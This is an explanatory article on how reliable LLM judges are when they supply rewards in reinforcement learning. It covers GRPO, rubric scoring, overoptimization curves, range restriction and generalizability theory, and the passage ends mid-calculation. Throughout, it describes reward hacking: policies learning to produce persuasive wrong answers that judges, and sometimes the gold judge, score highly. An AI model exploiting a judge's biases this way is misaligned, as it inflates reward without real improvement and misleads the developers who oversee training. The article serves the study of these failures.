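# How reliable AI judges stay when they grade a policy in training

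## What does an AI judge do in a training loop, and what does reliable mean there?

In reinforcement learning, a language model called the policy writes answers, each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a mathematics problem with a known result, a short program can score the answer by comparing its final number with an answer key. No such program exists for a medical consultation or a short story, so developers often use a second language model, called the judge, to score those.

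The use of AI judges in training grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model (a network that outputs a single number) to their choices. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced the human comparisons about harmlessness with comparisons by a language model working from a written list of principles. The general method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and Google researchers tested it against human feedback in 2023. RLAIF is cheaper, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the policy now trains toward one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

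Judges have since taken a more direct role in training. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used AI verdicts indirectly. An earlier model compared pairs of answers, and DeepSeek used 66,000 of those pairs to train a reward model for helpfulness. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, where the score rises without the answers getting better. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped reward models of this kind and had a language model grade hard-to-verify tasks against written criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, instruction following, healthcare and scientific assistance among the areas where judges now supply the reward.

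### One training step

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, describe a typical set-up. In each step, the policy receives a batch of prompts and samples eight answers to each, with enough randomness that they differ. The judge receives each answer with its prompt and grading instructions, and returns a score from 0 to 9. The training code turns the scores into rewards, compares each answer's reward with those of the other seven, and changes the policy's weights slightly. The next step samples new answers from the changed policy. Liu and colleagues ran up to 1,200 of these steps, which took about 120 hours, and the judges that reasoned before scoring needed as many GPUs as the policy did.

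A checkpoint is the policy as saved at a given training step. On-policy outputs are sampled from the current checkpoint rather than taken from a fixed test set.

The comparison within each group of answers is the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. For $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, answer $i$ gets the advantage

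$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and the update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of eight answers, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. The mean reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation is about 0.263. Each of the six good answers gets an advantage of +0.47, the seventh gets −0.28 and the last gets −2.56, so this step mostly pushes the policy away from its worst answer.

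Now suppose the judge misreads the worst answer and gives it 1.0. The mean becomes 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.1. The six good answers get an advantage of 0, the seventh gets −2, and the worst gets +2. One wrong score out of eight therefore makes the update reinforce only the worst answer.

Since only differences within a group count, a judge that overscores all eight answers by the same amount does no harm. A judge that gives all eight the same score contributes no training signal, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) states in a lemma. Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger problem, because when the answers are about equally good, it turns random variation in the second decimal of the judge's scores into a full-sized training signal. If seven answers get 0.80 and the eighth gets 0.81, the eighth has an advantage of +2.65, exactly as it would if the scores were 0 and 1. The textbook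 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division, though this gives less weight to hard questions that only a few answers get right.

Many set-ups also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy. Liu and colleagues left it out because it did not improve their results.

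### Forms of judge

The judge in that example gave each answer a single score. Liu and colleagues refined this slightly by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, instead of using the one digit it would print. This gives fractional rewards and fewer ties.

A pairwise judge receives two answers and picks the better one. This format is common in benchmarks, but GRPO needs a number for each answer, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that relative preferences do not directly supply one. Pairwise judging also requires many calls. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

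A rubric judge checks an answer against a list of criteria, often written for that particular prompt. Zhang and colleagues give the usual formula. The judge returns a verdict $z_k$, true or false, for each criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if not. Negative weights mark faults. Suppose that a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the reader to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and −4 for inventing a drug dose. An answer that does all three earns (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 0.5.

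Any of these judges can work with or without a correct answer to compare against. When a judge has a reference answer, much of its job is checking whether the response matches it. A reference-free judge has to work out whether the response is right, so its verdicts on hard questions are limited by its own knowledge. Tools help with some criteria. The judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* runs Python code to check mechanical requirements and uses its own reasoning for questions of meaning.

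### Three senses of "reliable"

People call a judge reliable when it gives the same verdict on the same answer twice, when it agrees with other judges, or when it agrees with the gold label. The gold label is whatever a study treats as correct, such as an answer key, a human rating or a stronger judge's verdict. Measurement theory generally uses "reliability" only for the first two, which are kinds of consistency. It treats the third as a matter of validity, which is whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure.

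The first two can hold perfectly while the third fails. Suppose two judges grade five answers to a physics question, and both score long, confident derivations too highly.

| Answer | Judge A, first run | Judge A, second run | Judge B | Gold label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, correct | accept | accept | accept | correct |
| Long, correct | accept | accept | accept | correct |
| Short, wrong | reject | reject | reject | wrong |
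| Long, wrong | accept | accept | accept | wrong |
| Long, wrong (another error) | accept | accept | accept | wrong |

Judge A agrees with itself and with judge B on all five answers, but with the gold label on three. It accepts two of the three wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 67%.

Wang, Hao and colleagues write a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and this makes it easy to see what went wrong. Running the judge many times and averaging shrinks the noise but leaves the bias where it was. A second judge helps only if its biases are different. That is why *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures how far judges' errors correlate separately from how accurate each judge is. (How much of the variation in scores comes from each source is a question for later.)

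Real judges can also be consistent but biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, collecting about 541,000 judgments in all. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, but both were swayed by the order of the two answers. When each pair is shown in both orders, the answer placed first should win 50% of the time. For these two judges, its win rate was off by 19 and 12.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by only 0.2 points, so not every judge has this bias to a large degree.

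Position bias is easy to test for. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a less visible failure, in which a judge gives consistent verdicts but misses changes that should alter them. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, such as a change of register. They changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that changed the right answer, such as stretching a finding about one basin to all basins. These figures cover only overclaiming, and judges may well do better on other kinds of judgment.

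Agreement with gold labels also needs careful interpretation. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human choices on 84.9% of comparisons in MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, but Norman and colleagues put its Cohen's kappa at 0.51. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The gold label is often just another model's verdict. Zhang and colleagues used a majority vote of three stronger models. Liu and colleagues used a single model, gpt-oss-120b, and later found that some of their policies had learned to write answers that also fooled it.

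Training reports do not always test reliability in the third sense. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) ran its judge at a low temperature to make it repeatable, but reports that it had not yet measured the judge's agreement with people or with other judges. Its main check was the reward on held-out prompts, scored by the same judge. This shows that the gains carry over to new prompts, but not that the judge is right. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, is more explicit about this gap. It first checks whether the differences each judge finds between answers are larger than the judge's own noise. It treats this as a quick first filter and leaves validity to subject experts.

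A judge's usefulness in training may depend on more than how often it agrees with the gold labels. Zhang and colleagues compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings matched the gold labels less often than verdicts in all four settings, but the policies trained on ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because finer scores break ties, which gives GRPO differences in reward to learn from. Most of the gains were small, and the model that graded the final policies belongs to the same family as the judge, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

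### A set of outputs that does not stay put

Repeatability, agreement between judges and agreement with gold labels are all numbers computed on some particular set of answers, and they can change a lot when the set does. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, which has harder items. (JudgeBench labels also record objective correctness, where MT-Bench has human preferences, so the answers themselves may not explain the whole drop.)

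In reinforcement learning, the set of answers a judge grades changes by design, because training changes the policy that writes them. A developer might validate a judge on answers from the starting policy or from other models and find it accurate. After a thousand training steps, that accuracy figure describes answers the policy may no longer produce. Training also favours whatever answers the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake, so the new set is not random. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) contrasts this with benchmarks for reward models, which test whether a judge ranks a given good answer above a given bad one, whereas in training the scoring rule also determines which answers the policy learns to write.

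Liu and colleagues fine-tuned judges with and without a reasoning step, and the two kinds agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree on a fixed test set. They differed in training, where policies trained with the non-reasoning judges earned ever higher rewards from their own judge while the gold judge's scores began to fall. The judge's own score could not have revealed the problem. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) notes that the score used as the reward is bound to rise, so it is weak evidence that the policy has improved. In that study, two other judges re-scored the answers with a reference answer and no access to the training rubric.

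New outputs are not always harder to grade, though. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), human annotators checked several judges on 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. Most of the judges agreed with the humans more often on the later answers, and Qwen2.5-72B, the judge used in training, reached 95% agreement on them. The suggested explanation is that the trained models answered more definitively, which made their answers easier to grade. The questions were short and factual with known answers, which is about as favourable a case as a judge will get, and 100 answers per stage is a small sample. Still, the result means that a loss of accuracy has to be measured rather than assumed.

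How to interpret a change in a judge's accuracy depends on whether the judge stays fixed. A frozen judge keeps the same weights and instructions throughout training, so if it becomes less accurate, the answers it grades must have changed. One experiment in *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) took all its rewards from a frozen judge with 35 billion parameters. Each candidate idea's grade was the majority vote over repeated runs, which reduces noise but not bias.

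Other developers update the judge during training. *DeepSeekMath* warned in 2024 that an old reward model might no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy, and it described a loop that retrains the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the same network writes and grades the answers, and training improves it at both. An updated judge can learn about new kinds of answer, but its standard can also shift along with the policy, so a reward of 0.8 at step 100 may not represent the same quality as 0.8 at step 1,000.

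## How can a judge that never changes become less accurate?

A judge's accuracy is an average over the mix of answers it grades. When training changes that mix, the average can fall even if the judge grades each kind of answer as accurately as before.

### Selecting for the judge's errors

In symbols, the sum of true quality, bias and noise that Wang and colleagues use for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

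$$J(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

They define reward hacking as a rise in the average of $b$ over the policy's outputs while the average of $q$ stays level or falls. The average of $b$ can rise without $b$ changing for any answer, because the policy can write answers with a large $b$ more often.

Noise has a different effect. Suppose a bad answer gets a high score by luck. The update makes similar answers slightly more likely, but the next one is just as likely to be unlucky, so over thousands of samples these pushes roughly cancel. A systematic error pushes the policy the same way every time. (A judge run without any randomness has no $\varepsilon$, and its odd reactions to single answers count as bias. The policy can still exploit only the ones that recur, because it rarely writes the same long answer twice.)

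Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* for a judge that accepts or rejects answers. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on anything else about the prompt or output. The false-positive rate (FPR) then stays constant throughout training. A systematic error depends on something else in the prompt or output, so the FPR can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the error. In one of their experiments, the FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50.

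Random errors still have a cost, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, express in one line. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the judge accept wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and reject correct ones with probability $\rho^-$. The expected reward is

$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $\rho^+$ (the judge's false positive rate) and leaves the true signal multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, where $\rho^-$ is the false negative rate. If the judge has a false positive rate of 11% and a false negative rate of 5%, 84% of the signal remains. According to the survey, random errors mostly slow learning, but they can also lower the final accuracy when the number of steps is fixed or a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model.

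To see exactly what optimisation does to the bias, it helps to look at the policy that training with a KL penalty aims for. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, the objective is to maximise the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$. The exact solution is the tilted policy

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\bar J(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

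where $\bar J = q + b$ is the expected score and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A smaller $\beta$ means harder optimisation. As Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out, nobody can compute this policy for a real language model, because $Z$ sums over every possible answer. Actual training only approximates it.

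The tilted policy has a convenient property. Let $\lambda = 1/\beta$ measure how hard the policy is optimised. For one prompt, the average of any quantity $f$ then changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}(f, \bar J)$$

- For the score itself, the rate is $\mathrm{Var}(\bar J)$, which is never negative. The average score always goes up or stays level.
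- For the bias, it is $\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Cov}(b,q)$. The average bias rises unless the judge underrates good answers strongly enough to outweigh the first term.
- For true quality, it is $\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Cov}(b,q)$. Quality rises too, until the remaining answers differ little in quality and the worse ones are the ones the judge overrates.

In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) uses the same identity to argue that the gap between score and true value widens for as long as the judge's error covaries positively with its score.

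### Three kinds of answer

Suppose a policy writes correct answers, ordinary wrong answers and a few persuasive wrong answers, and the judge accepts each kind at a fixed rate.

| Kind of answer | Judge accepts | Share before training | Share after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong, ordinary | 10% | 69% | 20% |
| Wrong, persuasive | 90% | 1% | 50% |

Before training, the judge accepts 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.69 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.363 of all answers. Of that, 0.078 comes from wrong answers, which make up 0.70 of the total, so the FPR is 0.078/0.70 = 0.11. The same sums with the later shares give the right-hand column here:

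| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate (the average reward) | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| False-positive rate | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Policy's true accuracy | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The reward has more than doubled even though the policy is no better, and the judge is now right about half the time. The judge still accepts each kind of answer at the same rate as before. In the decomposition, the average bias rose from 0.063 to 0.455, which accounts for the entire rise in the reward.

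A validation set would probably not have revealed this. A set of 200 answers from the starting policy would contain about two persuasive wrong ones, and 13% of such sets would contain none. The overall FPR of 11% wouldn't have revealed it either, because a judge that accepted every wrong answer with 11% probability would have the same FPR, and its FPR would stay at 11% however the policy changed.

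The tilted policy produces these shares if we assume that the policy always solves 30% of the prompts and never solves the rest. On the solved prompts, all answers have the same expected score, so the tilt changes nothing. On the others, a persuasive answer has an expected score of 0.90 and an ordinary one 0.10, so the tilt multiplies the odds of a persuasive answer by $\exp(0.8/\beta)$. Those odds rose from 1:69 to 50:20, a factor of 172.5, so $\beta \approx 0.155$.

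The assumption matters a lot. Suppose instead that every prompt starts with the same mixture of 30%, 69% and 1%, with the same judge and $\beta$ as before. Correct answers now compete with persuasive ones on every prompt, and they have a slightly higher expected score (0.95 against 0.90) and start out much more common. The tilted policy ends up 97% correct. The FPR still rises to 0.67, because the balance between the two kinds of wrong answer shifts just as before, but only 3% of answers are wrong, and the judge's accuracy rises slightly to 0.93. So a rising FPR doesn't by itself mean that training has failed. The damage in the original example comes from prompts on which the policy has no correct answer to reinforce. A shift towards correct answers might also partly explain why most judges in *Beyond Reasoning* agreed with humans more often after training.

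Real policies presumably fall between these two cases. They also share weights across prompts, which the tilt does not model, so a persuasive style learned on hard questions could spread to questions the policy used to get right.

Even without selection, a frozen judge can lose accuracy because stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, though none of the models had been trained against it.

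A frozen scorer does not always become less accurate. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took its reward from a frozen critic, a network that estimates whether an answer will turn out to be correct. In the runs that trained normally, the critic's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones showed no significant trend over 310 steps. Training on an uncalibrated version of the same score did go wrong, and responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. This counts against one possible explanation for the critic's stable accuracy, that the policies could not reach any large error in its scoring.

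### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

The classic measurements of this effect were made on reward models, before most training used language models as judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. To optimise the policy, they used either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

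The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, flattened and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - c\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - c\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ have different fitted values for each method. Roughly, $a$ is how much the policy gains early on and $c$ is how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2c$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/c-1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it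 correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, a KL of about 10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). For comparison, the shift in the three-kinds example takes only about 1.7 nats per prompt, the same as best-of-14. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller $c$, so the gold score peaked higher. Proxies with fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are limited evidence. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping the run early, because the policy ended at an earlier point on the same curve. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. They also estimate that dividing the run into $k$ rounds and retraining the proxy each time would add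 $c\,d\log k$ to the final gold score, if the constants stay the same.

Why does the gold score fall, rather than just rise more slowly than the proxy's? Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to true quality plus independent noise. Picking high scorers then partly picks lucky ones, as when the winner of an auction turns out to have overestimated the item's value. If quality and noise are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings

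$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

points of quality on average. That is less than the score promises, but it's never negative, so noise of this kind can't turn the curve downwards. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, where its score stops tracking quality. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better, for example, because that was true of every length in its training data. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same breakdown in a traffic simulation, where a policy earned a high proxy reward by leaving cars stopped on an on-ramp indefinitely. That was very unlikely under the starting policy, since human drivers hardly ever do it.

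Later studies have supported the general shape more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fit these too, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the formula's logarithm may not mean much.

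*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the initial rise. It models answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and proves that no policy within a KL budget $K$ can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which matches the square-root rise. The amount of preference data sets a second limit on the gain, roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ comparisons. If this scaling held exactly, doubling the gain available from a thousand comparisons would require a trillion.

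They tested the second ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%, so there is little reason to prefer one logarithmic form over the other. These experiments also reweighted or selected answers from a fixed pool and did not train a policy.

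Khalaf and colleagues argue that under the tilted policy or best-of-$n$, true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, but that is too general, because average quality can change direction more than once if quality goes up, down and up again as the judge's score increases. The claim holds if quality has at most one peak or trough along the judge's scale.

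The policy's accuracy may also not improve even early in training. In GRPO runs reported in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), one frozen judge's false positive rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47 while the policy's accuracy on held-out problems stayed at 0.33. However, rewarding that policy for correct answers also gave no detectable gain.

None of the fitted curves come from training against a prompted judge with a rubric, so I would not apply their constants to that kind of judge. Gao and colleagues also say that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

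### When the answers become too alike

A frozen judge's scores can also become less informative without the policy exploiting anything. Measurement theory defines reliability as the share of variance in scores that reflects real differences, which is the same fraction that appeared above:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

Suppose that early in training, the true quality of the answers in a group has a variance of 1.0, and the judge's errors add a variance of 0.25. Reliability is 1.0/1.25 = 0.80. Training then makes the answers more alike, and the true variance falls to 0.25. The judge's errors stay the same size, but reliability falls to 0.25/0.50 = 0.50. If everything is normally distributed, the chance that the judge puts two random answers in the right order falls from 85% to 75%. Psychometricians call this range restriction,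 and it is why an exam that separates a whole year group well may be useless for ranking its five best students.

GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the example, that standard deviation falls from 1.12 to 0.71, while the noise keeps a standard deviation of 0.5. After the division, the noise in a typical advantage grows from 0.45 to 0.71, an increase of 58%. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a general lower bound on the error in a prompt's estimated update, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers when the reward was noisy and continuous, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

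The solved prompts in the three-kinds example are an extreme case. All eight answers in a group are correct, so the true variance is zero, but the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. If these rejections are independent, about a third of the groups contain at least one. When there is exactly one, the update pushes the policy away from that correct answer as strongly as if it were the only wrong one in the group. Random rejections will mostly cancel out over time, but if the judge is rejecting an unusual notation, the policy will learn to avoid it.

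Range restriction also affects how developers should read published reliability figures. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined KR-20, a standard coefficient for tests made up of yes/no items. It estimates how consistently the items rank the people taking the test. With a judge, the answers take the place of the people and the rubric's criteria take the place of the items. For $K$ criteria, where $p_j$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores,

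$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

This formula doesn't take into account whether the verdicts are right. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 constructed science answers against ten criteria each. The judge got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong on the 180 answers with usable output, and KR-20 for its verdicts was 0.5223. KR-20 was 0.5231 when computed on the gold labels, which contain no errors. The two values are this close partly by luck, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient.

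Zhu then simulated judges with different error rates on sets of answers that varied more or less in quality. Each answer had its own probability of meeting a criterion, drawn from a range centred on 0.5, and the width of that range set the spread. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 depended almost entirely on the spread:

| Width of the range | Mean KR-20 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 0.01 |
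| 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 |

Realistic changes in the judge's error rate affected KR-20 much less. At the widest spread, raising the error rate from 0% to 5% lowered KR-20 by 0.04. KR-20 was 0.451 for a judge with a 10% error rate on a set of width 0.6, and 0.457 for a judge with a 20% error rate on a set of width 0.8.

A developer who computes KR-20 at every checkpoint could therefore see it fall steadily just because the policy's answers are becoming more uniform. Zhu suggests also computing KR-20 on gold labels for the same answers. If that falls by the same amount, the drop is not evidence that the judge has become worse.

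## Where does the variation in a judge's scores come from?

KR-20 can't isolate the judge's effect on the scores because all the scores come from the same judge. Zhu explains that a single judge with a single set of instructions has no variance component of its own, and its errors get mixed into the differences between answers and between criteria. To measure the judge's effect, a developer needs scores for the same answers from other judges, or at least from the same judge with differently worded instructions.

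Generalizability theory is the standard way to analyse such scores. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for educational tests, where a student's mark depends partly on the question and the examiner. Some examiners are now language models. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) compared two human raters with seven AI raters on 120 essays by students of Chinese and found the humans more reliable overall.

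### Splitting a score into parts

The analysis starts from the object of measurement, the thing the scores are supposed to distinguish. Any condition that could have been different is a facet. For a training run, the natural object is the checkpoint, and the facets are the test prompts, the judges, the wording of the judges' instructions and repeat runs of a judge on the same answer. In a fully crossed design, every checkpoint answers every prompt, and every judge scores every answer several times under every wording.

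With just one wording, the score that judge $j$ gives checkpoint $c$ on prompt $i$ in run $r$ is

$$X_{cijr} = \mu + \nu_c + \nu_i + \nu_j + \nu_{ci} + \nu_{cj} + \nu_{ij} + \nu_{cij} + e_{cijr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and the other terms are departures from it:

- $\nu_c$ is how well the checkpoint scores on average over all prompts and judges.
- $\nu_i$ is how easy the prompt is, $\nu_j$ is how lenient the judge is, and $\nu_{ij}$ is extra leniency on a particular prompt.
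- $\nu_{ci}$ is how much better the checkpoint does on this prompt than its average and the prompt's easiness would predict.
- $\nu_{cj}$ is how much higher this judge scores this checkpoint than its general leniency would predict, and $\nu_{cij}$ is the same thing on a single prompt.
- $e_{cijr}$ is variation from run to run.

Each term has a variance, such as $\sigma^2_{cj}$, called a variance component. A G-study (generalizability study) estimates these components from data. Adding wordings as a facet raises the number of components from eight to sixteen, because wording can interact with everything else.

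A judge's reliability depends heavily on the object being scored. A judge can rank checkpoints reliably over hundreds of prompts even if its reward for any one answer is mostly noise. In a GRPO update, the object is the single answer, because the update depends on which answer in a group scores higher, and there are no test prompts to average over.

### A G-study by hand

Suppose a policy trains against judge A, and judges B and C also score three of its checkpoints. Each score is averaged over enough prompts that sampling noise is negligible.

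| Checkpoint | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Step 500 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Step 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The interaction between checkpoint and judge for each score is the score minus its row mean and its column mean, plus the overall mean. For judge A at step 1,000, this gives 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.10. The squares of all nine results add up to 0.030. A table with three rows and three columns has (3 − 1)(3 − 1) = 4 degrees of freedom for the interaction, so $\sigma^2_{cj}$ = 0.030/4 = 0.0075.

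The row means have a variance of 0.01, which includes a third of the interaction variance because each row mean averages three judges. Subtracting that third gives $\sigma^2_c$ = 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075. The same correction to the column means gives $\sigma^2_j$ = 0.0175 − 0.0025 = 0.015.

The largest component is therefore leniency. Judge B scores everything 0.20 higher than judge C, which doesn't affect comparisons between checkpoints. The interaction is more of a problem, since it is as large as the checkpoint component. If a developer picked one of these judges at random, on average half of the variance between checkpoints in that judge's scores would be specific to the judge.

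### From components to other designs

A D-study (decision study) uses the components to predict how reliable a different design would be, with $n_i$ prompts, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs. The variance of the error in comparing checkpoints, which the theory calls relative error, is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{ci}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{cj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{cij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

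and the generalizability coefficient is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c + \sigma^2_\delta}$$

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and 0.8 is a conventional target. (Because $\sigma^2_c$ is in the numerator, the coefficient is subject to range restriction like any other reliability ratio.)

The formula for relative error leaves out $\sigma^2_i$, $\sigma^2_j$ and $\sigma^2_{ij}$ because the same judges score every checkpoint on the same prompts, so an easy prompt or a lenient judge raises all the scores equally. Absolute error adds these three components, each divided by its own number of draws. It is the right measure for comparing a score with a fixed pass mark or with scores from another panel. In the example above, one judge gives a reliability of 0.0075/(0.0075 + 0.0075) = 0.50 for relative comparisons but only 0.0075/(0.0075 + 0.0075 + 0.015) = 0.25 for absolute ones.

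Leniency can be a big part of the error in absolute scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges score answers from a safety benchmark and found that judge-related terms made up 73% of the variance of the average score. In a second test, on comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena, the usual 95% confidence interval for one judge and one wording contained the whole panel's average only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. It contained that average more often with 100 comparisons, because more data narrows the interval around the one judge's average, which may differ from the panel's. Messing's model has no term for the interaction between systems and judges, so we can learn little from it about rankings.

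Now take some made-up components for a training run, in squared points on a scale from 0 to 5: 0.04 for checkpoint, 0.30 for checkpoint × prompt, 0.01 for checkpoint × judge, 0.20 for the three-way interaction and 0.30 for the residual. With one judge, 100 prompts and one run, the relative error variance is

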